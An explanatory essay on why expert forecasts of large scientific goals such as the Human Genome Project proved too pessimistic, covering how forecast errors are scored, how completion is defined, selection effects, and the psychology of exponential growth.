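# Why experts underestimated the Human Genome Project and other large scientific goals, and what that says about forecasting

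## What it means for a forecast to be too pessimistic

In the mid-1980s David Baltimore, a Nobel Prize-winning biologist, estimated that it would take a hundred years to sequence the human genome, the roughly three billion chemical letters of human DNA. Many of his colleagues agreed. The Human Genome Project, an international and mostly publicly funded effort, began in 1990, and its leaders declared it complete in April 2003.

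People have concluded from this and similar stories that experts underestimate what science can do. *Notes from a Revolution*, a 2017 retrospective in Issues in Science and Technology by three scientists who had directed biological research at the US Department of Energy, ends with the lesson that nobody should underestimate the scientific community's ability to solve seemingly impossible problems. The essay *Overconfident Pessimism* goes further and criticizes scientists who agree that the future is very hard to predict, then state with confidence that a particular technology is more than fifty years away. If this pattern is real, readers should shift expert estimates for hard goals to earlier dates.

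Psychologists who study planning have found that people are often too optimistic, rather than too pessimistic, about when they will finish a project. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, asked 37 students near the end of an honours thesis when they would hand it in. The 33 who finished before the records closed had predicted an average of 33.9 days but took 55.5. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky had named this the planning fallacy in 1979. People expect their own project to run to plan even when they know that most similar projects ran late.

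Both findings can be true, because they concern different forecasts. Baltimore was judging whether anyone could finish an enormous task in a reasonable time, while the students were planning their own work. In a later experiment, Buehler and colleagues compared the two kinds of forecast directly. Students predicted when they would finish a computer assignment, and 123 other students, who had read about them, predicted when they would finish it. The work took 6.8 days on average, longer than the 5.5 days predicted by the students doing it and shorter than the 8.5 days predicted by the onlookers.

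Buehler and colleagues warn against concluding that insiders are optimists and outsiders pessimists. They think onlookers rely on the person's past record, so onlookers should also predict too early a finish whenever a task takes longer than earlier ones. Biologists also doubted that the genome project was possible, a doubt nobody had about a computer assignment.

### Three kinds of forecast

A feasibility verdict is a judgement on whether, or roughly when, anyone can reach a goal. Wilbur Wright recalled in a 1908 speech that he had told his brother Orville in 1901 that man would not fly for fifty years. The brothers flew in 1903. Such verdicts often come from people outside the project, though Wilbur's did not. They tend to be round numbers, and usually nobody has agreed on what would prove them wrong.

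An official schedule is the completion date and budget that a project's own planners commit to. In 1957, planners estimated that the Sydney Opera House would be finished in early 1963 and cost $7 million. A scaled-down building opened in 1973 and cost $102 million. Planners also use schedules to get money, and may skew them for that reason.

Independent forecasts come from people who estimate a date on stated terms but do not run the project. They include surveys, forecasting tournaments, models that extend a trend, and bets. Strategic Genomics' *When will the human genome project be complete?* describes a bet that the biologist Trey Ideker and a counterpart made in 1998. They agreed in advance to settle it by counting the letters in the assembled sequence at midnight on 31 December 2005.

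The genome project attracted forecasts of all three kinds, so the claim that "experts were too pessimistic about the genome" is ambiguous. According to NHGRI's *International Consortium Completes Human Genome Project* (2003), the announcement by the US institute that led the work, planners originally told Congress that the project would be finished by the end of 2005. The official schedule was therefore also too pessimistic, even though planners tend to underestimate how long their projects will take (the planning fallacy). However, its error was less than three years, compared with about eighty for Baltimore's forecast.

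### Scoring a forecast

For a forecast that names a date, the error is

error = predicted date − actual date.

A forecast is too pessimistic if the achievement came sooner than forecast, which gives a positive error, and too optimistic if it came later, which gives a negative error. The terms describe timing, not the forecaster's feelings about the achievement. Someone who dreads an invention and predicts it will arrive fifty years later than it does has made a pessimistic forecast, even if they found the later date comforting.

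| Forecast | Kind | Predicted | Actual | Error in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baltimore on the human genome | Feasibility verdict | about 2085 | 2003 | about +82 |
| Wright on human flight | Feasibility verdict | 1951 | 1903 | +48 |
| Date given to Congress for the genome | Official schedule | end of 2005 | April 2003 | +2.7 |
| Sydney Opera House | Official schedule | early 1963 | 1973 | about −10 |

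Averaging forecast errors with their signs measures bias, while averaging them without signs measures how far off people were. Two forecasts that miss by +10 and −10 years have an average signed error of zero, although both were bad. When researchers asked the thesis students to assume that everything would go as poorly as it possibly could, their predictions went from an average of 21.6 days too early to 6.9 days too early, but the typical miss barely changed, at 23.2 days against 22.6. The gloomier question pushed all the dates back without helping to identify which students would be late. Similarly, subtracting a fixed number of years from expert forecasts may remove a bias, but it won't make a particular forecast much more informative.

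Forecasts stated as probabilities need to be judged differently. If a forecaster gives a goal a 10% chance of success by 2010 and a team succeeds in 2009, the forecast looks bad, but events with a 10% chance do happen. A common measure, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. This forecaster gets (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81, and someone who had said 90% gets 0.01. One such score proves little. But if the same forecaster gives 10% to each of twenty separate goals and teams reach six of them, when two would be expected, the forecasts start to look too pessimistic.

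Historical forecasts rarely allow this kind of check. *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, a review by the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy of forecasts that looked ten or more years ahead, found that forecasters seldom stated their confidence as a number and instead used words like "possibly" and "likely". It also found few baselines to compare the forecasts with. A forecaster who makes only safe predictions will often be right, so a score is meaningful only when compared with that of a simple method, such as extending the existing trend in a straight line.

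Some forecasts can't be judged yet. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a medical research charity, estimated that it would take up to 17 years to map the mouse connectome, the complete wiring diagram of the animal's 70 million neurons. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026), thinks new methods could make it possible in about five. Nobody has mapped a whole mouse brain yet, so the twelve-year difference doesn't show that the Wellcome estimate was too pessimistic, and the newer estimate may turn out to be less accurate.

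Forecasts that can't be scored yet also distort any tally of those that can. Suppose that in 2000 a hundred specialists, each working on a different goal, all predict that success will take sixty years. By 2030 a few have reached their goals, and their forecasts are counted as too pessimistic. Nobody can tell which forecasts were too optimistic until 2060. Someone who counts in 2030 will therefore find that every forecast that can be scored was too pessimistic, even if sixty years was a good average estimate. For a goal that hasn't been reached, such as commercial fusion power, the distortion is in the opposite direction, because the only forecasts that have failed so far are those that predicted success too early.

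This is a selection effect, in which some cases are more likely than others to be recorded or remembered. A simpler example is that people still quote Wright's prediction that flight was fifty years away, but not the sceptics who correctly said that some forgotten flying machine would stay on the ground. Open Philanthropy noticed that believers in long-range forecasting list the prescient forecasts, while doubters list the badly wrong ones. Readers of *Overconfident Pessimism* objected on the same grounds. One asked how anybody could call people overconfident without counting the pessimistic predictions that came true. Another pointed out that in 1964 the moon landing looked a few years away, and it was. The essay now has a note withdrawing its claim that the scientists it discussed were overconfident, because their other predictions might have turned out well.

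### What counts as done, and on what budget

A forecast can be called too pessimistic or too optimistic only once people agree on its resolution criterion, the stated test that decides whether the event has happened. Suppose a forecaster in 1990 predicts that biologists will have "the sequence" of some animal's genome in 2005. A rough draft covering nine-tenths of the genome appears in 2002, a version that meets the field's agreed standard of accuracy in 2006, and a version without gaps in 2021. The forecast was three years too pessimistic if the draft counts, one year too optimistic if the sequence must meet the agreed standard, and 16 years too optimistic if it must have no gaps.

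The human genome had this ambiguity too. NHGRI called a sequence "finished" if it had fewer than one error per 10,000 letters and current technology could not reliably close any remaining gaps. The 2003 sequence met that standard, with about 99% of the gene-containing regions covered and fewer than 400 gaps left. But it missed the target that the consortium had set in 1999, which The Scientist's *The Long Road to a Complete Human Genome* describes as a final version by 2003 with all gaps closed. If the goal was medical progress rather than the sequence itself, much of the work still lay ahead in 2003. Researchers at ETH Zurich quoted by Medical Xpress (2010) expected that exploiting the results would take decades.

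Sometimes a forecast is worded too vaguely to test. Open Philanthropy examined a 1964 forecast that a central data storage facility "with wide access" would appear between 1971 and 1991. Given the growth of the internet, the decade in which this came true depends on whether "wide" means thousands, millions or billions of people.

A forecast can also look too pessimistic because the budget turned out larger than the forecaster assumed. Suppose an engineer says in 1990 that a project will take forty years at $10 million a year. The government then spends $100 million a year, and the team finishes in four. The engineer was not wrong, because a conditional forecast fails only if the condition holds and the result doesn't follow, and here the condition never held. The forecast even implied the right total cost, since forty years at $10 million and four years at $100 million both come to $400 million.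 If the team had finished for $150 million, there would be grounds to say that the engineer had overestimated the job itself.

The memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* makes a forecast of this type. It puts whole-brain emulation, a computer model detailed enough to reproduce the working of a particular brain, decades away unless highly capable AI arrives first. The estimate assumes that investment stays at its current, modest level, and the memo says that spending on the scale now going into AI would change the dates. Early success after such spending would therefore not refute the estimate.

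A condition protects a forecaster only if the forecaster states it at the time. Issues in Science and Technology defends Baltimore's estimate of a century as "about right" if sequencing technology had stayed at its 1985 level. That may be true, but a listener who wanted to know when the genome would be available and accepted that estimate would still have been wrong by about eighty years. The answer that listener needed depended mostly on the chance that the technology would improve.

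### Why some goals are easier to date than others

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, distinguish two kinds of work that a goal may require, grind and insight. Grind is work whose steps people know and can count, so progress depends on speed and resources. An example is sequencing another million letters of DNA on a machine of known output. Insight is a discovery that the goal needs and nobody can schedule, such as a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an unproved conjecture in mathematics. Many goals need both, and it can be hard to tell beforehand how much of each. Armstrong and Sotala would therefore trust a forecast based on grind only if the forecaster can show that no insight is missing.

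They also think that people are quite good at predicting grind, as long as they aren't directly involved in the project, and they cite an experiment by Buehler and colleagues. The experiment only partly supports this, because onlookers avoided the planners' optimism but were no more accurate. Onlookers were typically off by 2.7 days and planners by 1.8, a difference that was not statistically significant.

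*Overconfident Pessimism* speculates that Wright was close to the difficulties of flight, saw no way past them, and mistook his own ignorance for evidence that flight was far off. On this view, forecasters who don't know when an insight will come should widen their range of dates in both directions. Someone who says that breakthroughs are unpredictable can't also be certain that this one won't come within fifty years, and that certainty would be a mistake even if the fifty years turned out to be correct. This seems right, but some confident predictions that a goal won't be reached rest on knowledge of the obstacle. One commenter on the essay gave the example of near-light-speed travel, where physicists understand the size of the problem and can see that every practical means of propulsion falls far short.

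A forecaster can use a reference class, a set of comparable past cases, instead of reasoning about the work itself. To predict when a new opera house will be finished, the forecaster would find out how long the last twenty concert halls took. The essay *Planning Fallacy* recommends doing this without considering any of the project's special properties, and accepting the answer even if it sounds hideously long.

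That works well for concert halls, but it is harder to apply when nobody has built anything similar, because the forecast then depends mostly on which class of past projects the forecaster chooses. In 1985 biomedical science had no large, multi-year projects that drew on several disciplines, so a biologist who looked for precedents within the field would have found only small laboratories working at their own pace. A physicist might have compared the project to particle accelerators, and an engineer might have compared it to technologies whose output keeps doubling. All three could have used these precedents honestly and predicted very different dates.

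## The Human Genome Project: what was predicted and what happened

Several of the Human Genome Project's best-known opponents objected to its cost or thought the sequence would be of little use, but never predicted when the project would be finished. Its supporters did predict completion dates and costs, and some of them were badly wrong, mostly about cost.

### The forecasts, 1984 to 1988

The first estimate came from the University of California, Santa Cruz. Cook-Deegan writes in his history *The Human Genome Project* (1991) that the campus's chancellor, the biologist Robert Sinsheimer, wanted to win back a $36 million donation, which the university had returned after another donor offered to pay for an entire telescope. Sinsheimer looked for something equally grand in biology and settled on the human genome. According to *Mapping Our Genes* (1988), an Office of Technology Assessment study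 for the US Congress, his colleagues estimated in an October 1984 position paper that fifty technicians could approach completion in 10 to 20 years for about $100 million. They assumed that sequencing would keep speeding up at the exponential rate of the previous decade.

The predicted duration, counted from 1984, gives a date between 1994 and 2004, which was right. The predicted cost was about a twentieth of what the United States eventually spent, although the project did much more than sequence one genome.

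In May 1985 Sinsheimer brought a small group of experts to a workshop. *To Reveal the Genomes* (Sinsheimer, 2006) gives its topic as "Can We Sequence the Human Genome?" According to the UCSC Genomics Institute's *The 1985 Santa Cruz Workshop*, he recalled that the participants went from "extreme skepticism" to confidence that the project was feasible, and then began to argue about whether it was worth the cost. The workshop's notes record more doubt. The participants thought twenty people could make a physical map, an ordered set of DNA fragments from the chromosomes, in three to five years, but they called sequencing all three billion letters "not feasible" with the technology of the day. Both accounts can be right if the participants expected the technology to improve, which would fit their recommendation that early sequencing work concentrate on automation.

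That December a colleague told Charles DeLisi, who ran biological research at the US Department of Energy (DOE), that critics would call the project drudgery. DeLisi replied that there would be "some grind", and that the question was whether to spread it over 30 years or compress it into 10. He used "grind" much as Armstrong and Sotala later did, to mean work that more money could speed up. He expected to need $100 million to $150 million a year for somewhat more than a decade.

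Walter Gilbert of Harvard, who had shared a Nobel Prize for his work on sequencing DNA, presented the best-known estimates for the project at a Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory meeting in June 1986. Cook-Deegan's chapter *Early Skirmishes* (1994) sets out his reasoning. Laboratories were adding two million letters of DNA sequence a year, and at that rate a human genome would take over a thousand years. Gilbert thought it would take a hundred years without a special effort. He estimated that a dedicated project would take 30,000 person-years, or 2,000 people working for fifteen years, and cost about $3 billion at a dollar a letter.

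The cost caused an uproar among the biologists in the audience. But Gilbert's estimate assumed existing methods. The Office of Technology Assessment considered it obsolete within days, when the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) announced an automated sequencing machine. In July, speakers at a forum in Washington repeated the estimate of 30,000 person-years alongside one of 300, which assumed automation would make the work a hundred times faster.

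A hundred-year figure appears in the record of 1986, but it comes from Gilbert, a leading supporter, who was explaining why biology needed a project. Issues in Science and Technology attributed the figure to Baltimore three decades later. No source from the 1980s in which he gives the number has come to light. He may well have said it, and other biologists certainly doubted that anyone could sequence the genome in a reasonable time. It is also possible that people misattributed Gilbert's number to him.

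The official schedule began with the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science. In February 1988 a council committee, whose members had initially been divided, recommended a 15-year project costing about $200 million a year. The committee wanted to map the genome and study its important regions first, then sequence the rest as technology improved.

Two months later the Office of Technology Assessment projected that annual costs would rise from $47 million to $228 million over five years. It declined to project costs beyond that because the technology was too uncertain. For budgeting, it assumed that laboratories would sequence 50 million letters a year from the third year. Sequencing the whole genome at that pace would have taken sixty years, but the office warned that the estimate could prove "wildly high or low".

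| Date | Forecaster | Time or labour | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oct 1984 | Sinsheimer's colleagues | 50 technicians for 10 to 20 years | about $100 million, plus $25 million to start |
| May 1985 | Santa Cruz workshop | sequencing not feasible with current technology | no total |
| Dec 1985 | DeLisi | somewhat more than a decade | $100–150 million a year |
| Mar 1986 | Christian Burks, Los Alamos National Laboratory | 3,505 person-years | $0.5–2.5 billion |
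| June 1986 | Gilbert | 30,000 person-years, or 100 years with no special effort | about $3 billion |
| Apr 1987 | DOE advisory subcommittee | adequate automation within 5 years | $1.02 billion |
| Feb 1988 | National Research Council | 15 years | about $3 billion |
| Apr 1988 | Office of Technology Assessment | costs for 5 years only | $47 million rising to $228 million a year |
| 1980s, by later report | Baltimore | 100 years | none recorded |

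Forecasters who counted on better machines tended to expect sequencing to get cheap sooner than it did. The DOE subcommittee allowed only $60 million for the sequencing itself, or two cents a letter, and the project was still paying about nine cents in late 2002. At an Office of Technology Assessment workshop in 1987, there was some agreement that the price would fall to between 20 and 30 cents by the end of 1988. A decade later the project was still aiming for about 25 cents. These prices may not all cover the same steps, since some estimates left out the cost of preparing the DNA.

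### Doubts about feasibility and objections to the project

Robert Weinberg, a cancer biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), said that geneticists would be "wading through a sea of drivel" to reach a few islands of information. Only a small part of the genome codes for proteins, and he expected to learn little from the rest. But in *The Case Against Gene Sequencing*, an article from the late 1980s, he correctly predicted that the technical and logistical problems "likely will be overcome in short order".

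David Botstein, a geneticist, won loud applause at Cold Spring Harbor when he warned that a project like the Space Shuttle would "indenture" biologists, especially young ones. He also compared it to exploring the American West a millimetre at a time. He had earlier objected at Santa Cruz that, without the genomes of other species for comparison, the human sequence would be like Egyptian hieroglyphs without a Rosetta Stone. MIT Technology Review's *Botstein's Caveat* (2000) calls this the most prophetic objection of all. Planners later broadened the project to include maps and the genomes of other organisms, partly to win over biologists who didn't regard the human sequence as the main goal.

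Opposition continued into 1990. Martin Rechsteiner, a biochemist at the University of Utah, wrote to researchers across the country calling the project "a waste of national resources". He and Bernard Davis, a Harvard microbiologist, testified against it in the Senate. According to Issues in Science and Technology, Davis argued that individual researchers would map and sequence the genome anyway, working as they always had. Gilbert had estimated that this approach would take a hundred years. Congress funded the project, so we don't know how long it would have taken without it.

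Baltimore's surviving arguments are also about value. In *A Project Justified by Its Public Relations Value*, he called the project a ploy to raise money. He thought biologists already had the skills to develop "high-resolution maps and rapid sequencing techniques", and wanted each laboratory to apply them as it saw fit, starting with important genes. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that he thought the genome was out of reach, although a hundred years might have been his guess for this piecemeal approach. Time's *The Gene Hunt* (1989) reported that he had come to support the project.

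Others did doubt that the work was feasible. In *Gene Sequencing*, a letter to The Scientist, Kushner pointed out that biologists had needed considerable effort to sequence a virus with 49,000 letters and hadn't yet finished the bacterium *E. coli*, with about four million. The human genome was about 60,000 times longer than the virus. The worry was reasonable, and supporters had doubts too. Bruce Alberts, who chaired the National Research Council committee, recalled in NHGRI's 2003 announcement that in 1988 its members weren't sure whether 99.9% accuracy was possible or whether anyone could produce continuous sequence over millions of letters. The committee still proposed a 15-year schedule.

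Those who thought the sequence would take many decades therefore made the large forecasting error. Weinberg, Botstein, Davis and Rechsteiner may have misjudged the project's value, but that would be a separate mistake, and the completion date isn't evidence of whether they made it.

### From 6% to finished

The project began in 1990. By October 1998, when NHGRI and DOE published a new plan, its teams had completed about 6% of the human sequence. At the average pace of those eight years, the rest would have taken more than a century. The agencies nevertheless set the finishing date two years earlier, at the end of 2003, and promised a working draft of at least 90% of the genome by the end of 2001.

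They called this "highly ambitious, even audacious", but they had looked at how much the laboratories could now sequence rather than how much they had sequenced since 1990. They estimated that sequencing capacity had to grow only two to three times to meet the new date. An outsider who knew only that 6% of the genome had been sequenced would have had no reason to expect so small an increase to be enough.

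The timetable soon changed again. *The Human Genome Project* (Collins, Morgan and Patrinos, 2003), an account by three of the project's leaders, describes a meeting in Houston in February 1999, when the teams had sequenced less than 15% of the genome. Francis Collins proposed finishing the draft 18 months early, in the spring of 2000. Sequencing centres would have to increase their output about tenfold within months, and past attempts to do more than double or triple it in a year had nearly always failed. Their directors worried about the odds but agreed. By January 2000, the project's 20 centres were together sequencing 1,000 letters a second, compared with about 1,000 a day at the best-equipped single laboratory in the mid-1980s.

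On 26 June 2000, US President Bill Clinton and British Prime Minister Tony Blair announced the draft genome. Reporting from London that day, Walgate wrote in *Public or private?* that the project had covered 97% of the genome and sequenced 87%, but that only 24% met the 99.99% accuracy standard. He wrote that the teams needed two or three more years. They finished in April 2003. Walter Bodmer, a British geneticist who had proposed the name "Project 2000" in 1986, later admitted that his prediction had come true only with a little political licence.

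Collins and colleagues list what the project set out to do and what it achieved:

| Area | Goal | Result | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic map | 600 to 1,500 markers | 3,000 markers | Sept 1994 |
| Physical map | 30,000 tagged sites | 52,000 tagged sites | Oct 1998 |
| Human sequence | 95% of the gene-containing part at 99.99% accuracy | about 98% at that accuracy | Apr 2003 |
| Capacity and cost | 500 million finished letters a year at about $0.25 each | about 1,400 million a year at about $0.09 each | Nov 2002 |
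| Human variation | 100,000 single-letter differences | 3.7 million | Feb 2003 |
| Gene identification | full-length DNA copies of gene transcripts | 15,000 such copies | Mar 2003 |
| Other organisms | *E. coli*, yeast, a roundworm and a fruit fly | all four, plus drafts of others including mouse and rat | Apr 2003 |
| Studying gene function | develop genome-scale methods | five methods, including DNA microarrays | 1994 to 2002 |

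The project met or beat every numerical goal in the table. However, its leaders revised their plans in 1993 and 1998, and the capacity target comes from the 1998 plan. By then they knew a good deal about what their machines could do, so beating that target is less impressive than beating one set at the start.

NHGRI compares a final cost of $2.7 billion with the $3 billion that planners had mentioned to Congress, both in 1991 dollars. The $2.7 billion probably counts only American spending. In 1998 the US agencies expected to produce 60% to 70% of the sequence and foreign partners the rest, so the worldwide cost was probably higher. Gilbert's $3 billion estimate was also less accurate than it looks, because it covered only sequencing, at a dollar a letter. At the nine cents a letter that the centres were paying by late 2002, sequencing three billion letters would have cost about $270 million.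 Much of the real budget went on maps, new technology and other organisms.

In its first ten years, the Human Genome Project sequenced far more of the genome than a popular version of the story claims. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, says scientists had sequenced one ten-thousandth of the genome when the project began and only 2% after ten years. The first figure, about 300,000 letters, is plausible, since the Office of Technology Assessment put the total at "far fewer than 1 percent" in 1988. But the teams had reached 6% after eight years, and after ten they had a draft of most of the genome. Even by the strictest count, which includes only sequence at the final standard of accuracy, they had 24%.

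Kurzweil is right that most of the sequence came late. But by his numbers, the project went from 2% to nearly all of the genome in three years, a fiftyfold increase. The total actually grew about sixteenfold in four and a half years. His numbers therefore considerably overstate the final acceleration, and so exaggerate the mistake of a forecaster who missed it.

### What made the work faster

The project used a method for reading DNA that Frederick Sanger's group in Cambridge, England, published in 1977. A chemical reaction makes copies of a DNA fragment, each ending at a known letter, and sorting the copies by length reveals the order of the letters. At first the method could read only about 100 letters at a time. *Why sequence the genome of every species?*, a 2025 article, notes that after fifteen years of development it was still hard to read more than 1,000. Teams therefore had to break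 the genome into a huge number of overlapping fragments, read each one, and use software to fit them back together.

Engineers and biologists sped up sequencing during the project by removing one bottleneck after another, without finding a radically better way to read DNA. Fluorescent dyes replaced radioactive labels, so machines could detect the letters automatically. By 1989 a machine designed by Leroy Hood at Caltech could read 16,000 letters a day. At that rate, one machine would have needed about 500 years to read the genome once, and a hundred would have needed five. Hood wanted to reach 100,000 to a million letters a day before sequencing began in earnest. Researchers also automated DNA sample preparation and wrote better software to identify letters and assemble fragments.

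Capillary sequencers, which sort DNA in fine tubes, also sped up the work. They were new in 1999 and performed poorly for the first few months in the large centres that were relying on them to meet their schedule. Issues in Science and Technology estimates that the work would have taken many more years without them. Collins and colleagues agree that new technology was essential, but also credit management. Funders gave more money to centres that kept improving and dropped those that didn't. From 1998, the five largest centres shared technical advances in a weekly phone call.

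A private competitor, Celera Genomics, also entered in 1998, led by the biologist Craig Venter. According to MIT Technology Review, Michael Hunkapiller, who designed sequencing machines at Applied Biosystems, had persuaded Venter that the newest ones could sequence the human genome much sooner than people had thought. The public project first mapped large pieces of DNA and then sequenced each piece. Celera broke up the whole genome at once and used computers to reassemble it, a strategy called whole-genome shotgun sequencing. In their 1998 plan, NIH and DOE warned that this "may present significant assembly problems", but said they couldn't judge it until they had more data. Both strategies worked, according to a later assessment in Issues in Science and Technology.

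People still disagree about how much difference the rivalry made. *Progress, Challenges, and Surprises in Annotating the Human Genome*, a review article, credits competition from Celera with ending the slow years and spurring a large increase in resources. An article in *Issues in Science and Technology* also says the project would probably have finished later without Celera, but it was written by people who had directed biological research at DOE, whose biology office gave Celera's effort its initial funding.

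Collins and colleagues, who ran the public project, put less weight on the rivalry. They list Celera among the pressures behind the decision in Houston, but say that the heads of large centres had been calling for the work to speed up dramatically since the mid-1990s. Arnold Levine, then president of Rockefeller University, said in 2000 that Celera had the advantage of entering the race when it was nearly over.

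The dates fit both accounts. A few months after Celera was formed in May 1998, the agencies brought their deadline forward, but the new machines were arriving at the same time and had prompted Venter to start the company. Celera probably did speed up the draft, since Collins proposed finishing it 18 months early partly in response to fears that scientists might have to pay for access to the genome.

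But the rivalry can't explain much of the gap between the forecasts. If Celera accounted for the project's entire lead over its official deadline, it sped the project up by less than three years. The effect could be larger if the project would otherwise have run late, but even with a ten-year delay, the hundred-year estimate would have been about seventy years too long.

### How finished the sequence was

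The April 2003 sequence covered about 92% of the genome. NHGRI's figure of 99% referred only to the regions that contain genes. Many of the missing parts were long stretches of repeated DNA, such as those around the centromeres, the points where the two copies of a chromosome join before a cell divides. Assembly software joins fragments by matching their overlaps, so it can't place them correctly when thousands are nearly identical. In 2022 the Telomere-to-Telomere consortium, an international group, published a human sequence that closed the gaps. It had used machines that read much longer fragments.

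The last 8% of the sequence took nineteen years, longer than the whole project. The Office of Technology Assessment had anticipated something like this in 1988, when its analysts wrote that the last tenth of a physical map might take half or more of the total effort, and that maps with gaps would still be useful.

Project leaders had already excluded these regions from the goal, so they didn't redefine it in 2003 to hide the gaps. A footnote to the NHGRI plan of 1998 defines the finished genome as the part that "can be stably cloned and sequenced by current technology", and warns that the centromeres might not be done by 2003. Politicians and newspapers rarely repeated this footnote. The definition was sensible for scientists looking for genes, and it also made the deadline easier to meet because it excluded the DNA that was too hard to sequence with the technology of the time.

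| Forecast | Error if the June 2000 draft counts | Error for the standard met in April 2003 | Error if there must be no gaps (2022) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hundred years (about 2085) | about +85 years | about +82 years | about +63 years |
| Official schedule (end of 2005) | +5.5 years | +2.7 years | about −16 years |

The hundred-year estimate was far too pessimistic under every definition of completion. The official schedule was nearly right under the planners' own definition, and the project counts as an ordinary late one only if the sequence must have no gaps. The 2003 standard seems the fairest for judging the schedule, since the planners had written it down several years earlier and the result was good enough for what most biologists wanted to do. It would be unfair, though, to use the 2003 date against a sceptic who had doubted that anyone would soon read the whole genome from end to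 end.

### The medical promises

Supporters had promoted the project largely for its expected medical benefits. In 1989 the director of NIH predicted that it would open "new avenues for therapy", and the Utah geneticist Mark Skolnick told Time that medicine would finally become "predictive and preventive". Around the time of the draft genome, Collins predicted what genomics would achieve in each decade up to 2040, according to Genetic Engineering & Biotechnology News.

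Finding genes did get much faster. NHGRI counted fewer than 100 known human disease genes in 1990 and more than 1,400 in 2003. Treatments came much more slowly, because doctors can know which gene causes a disease without knowing how to correct its effects. MIT Technology Review made this point about two months after the draft announcement, noting that scientists had known the molecular cause of sickle-cell anaemia for decades without finding a cure. Vernon Ingram had identified the faulty part of the protein in 1957, but regulators in Britain and the United States didn't approve the first gene-editing treatment for the disease until 2023.

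Botstein told the magazine that biologists had "flown around the moon" but hadn't landed on it. By 1998 the sequencing teams knew how many letters remained and how many their machines read each day, so they could work out a completion date. Nobody knew how many discoveries it would take to get from a gene to a drug. The project's leaders therefore had much weaker grounds for predicting cures than for promising a sequence by 2003, even though they had just kept that promise.

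It is also hard to know how literally they meant the dates they predicted for medical advances. Eric Green, a later director of NHGRI, thought the genome project's success had encouraged scientists to make bold predictions, partly to inspire. A prediction meant to inspire may be useful even if its author doesn't expect it to come true on time.

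## Straight-line projections of work that speeds up

The genome project's teams finished about 6% of the human sequence in their first eight years and the rest in the next four and a half. A straight-line projection, which assumes that work will continue at its past or present pace, would have put the completion date more than a century too late. A popular explanation for pessimistic forecasts is that experts see how little a field has achieved so far and don't allow for it speeding up.

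### Estimating the time left

Suppose a team has completed a fraction f of a job in t years. Its average pace is f/t a year and a fraction 1 − f remains, so at that pace the rest will take

time remaining = t(1 − f)/f.

With f = 0.06 and t = 8, this is 8 × 0.94/0.06, or about 125 years.

Now suppose instead that the total amount of finished work doubles every T years. After s more years the total will be f × 2^(s/T), and the job is done when that equals 1. Solving for s gives

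time remaining = T log₂(1/f),

where log₂(1/f) is the number of doublings between f and the whole job. From 6% it takes four doublings to reach 96%, and slightly more to reach 100%. The rest of the job therefore takes about four years if T is one year, and about eight if T is two.

A more careful straight-line forecaster would use the current pace instead of the average. If the total doubles every T years, the current pace is f × 0.69/T a year, where 0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2. When T is one year, that is 4.2% of the job a year, over five times the average pace. At that rate, the remaining 94% would take about 23 years.

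| Assumption in October 1998 | Years remaining |
|---|---|
| Average pace of the first eight years | about 125 |
| Current pace, if the total has been doubling every year | about 23 |
| Total keeps doubling every two years | about 8 |
| Total keeps doubling every year | about 4 |
| What happened | 4.5 |

Most of the error in the 125-year projection comes from averaging in the slow early years. Figures that NHGRI published at the time allowed a better estimate. The agencies wanted capacity for at least 500 million finished letters a year and thought this would require a two- to threefold expansion, which implies that the centres could already finish 170 to 250 million a year. At that pace, with no further improvement, the rest of the genome would have taken 11 to 17 years.

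The doubling formula looks impressive here partly because a doubling time of one year is close to what followed. A forecaster in 1998 would have had to estimate the doubling time from the project's history, and nobody has a precise figure for how much of the genome was done in 1990. If it was 0.01%, as Kurzweil says, the total had doubled about nine times in eight years, and the formula predicts completion in spring 2002. If it was 0.1%, the prediction is spring 2004. If it was 0.5%, the prediction is late 2007, which is the least accurate of the three but off by less than five years.

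The agencies planned to finish a third of the sequence by the end of 2001 and all of it by the end of 2003. That schedule required the finished portion to double about every 15 months.

Straight-line thinking less clearly explains the hundred-year estimate. At the 1986 pace, sequencing the genome would have taken about 1,500 years, so Gilbert's estimate of a hundred years without a special effort already allowed for a large speed-up. A hundred years corresponds to annual output doubling about every 17 years, whereas finishing by 2003 required it to double roughly every two. In 1984, Sinsheimer's colleagues assumed that the exponential growth of the previous decade would continue, and they got the duration about right.

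### Experiments on exponential growth

Psychologists have found that most people underestimate how far a quantity that keeps doubling will grow, a tendency called exponential growth bias. In 1975 Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed people an index of pollution that rose from 3 in 1970 to 148 in 1974, growing by a factor of about 2.7 each year, and asked what it would be in 1979. If the growth continued, the answer was about 22,000. A straight-line projection, which adds the latest yearly increase five more times, gives only about 610. Teichman and Zamir (2022) report that 90% of participants gave less than half of the correct answer, and two-thirds gave less than a tenth.

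Wagenaar and Sagaria found that a simple model described the answers. If a series grows by a factor of e^b at each step, people continue it as though the factor were about e^(βb), where β is below 1. According to a later study, *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data*, β was typically below 0.2, and showing people more of the series did not help. A person with a β of 0.2 would treat the pollution index as growing by 22% a year instead of 170%, and predict about 400 for 1979.

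*Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth* found a considerably smaller bias for decreasing series than for increasing ones, whether people saw numbers or graphs. About a quarter of those who saw numbers extrapolated correctly. Technology costs usually fall, so the 1975 result may exaggerate how badly people would forecast them.

People can underestimate accelerating growth even when it has already happened. *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* asked people in March 2020 to guess the number of COVID-19 cases on each of the previous five days. The average guesses rose in nearly a straight line. They were too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, and underestimated the growth over the period by 45.7%.

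The wording of the question also makes a large difference to people's estimates. In the experiment in *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, participants considered a disease that would reach about a million cases in 30 days. When researchers gave the growth as a daily percentage, 90% of participants underestimated the number of cases, and the median answer was 15,000. When researchers gave it as a doubling time, 67% underestimated, and the median was 256,000. *Intuition and exponential growth* gives the growth as 26% a day in the first wording and a doubling every three days in the second. With slower growth, fewer participants underestimated: 65% when it was given as 9% a day, and 41% when it was given as a doubling every eight days.

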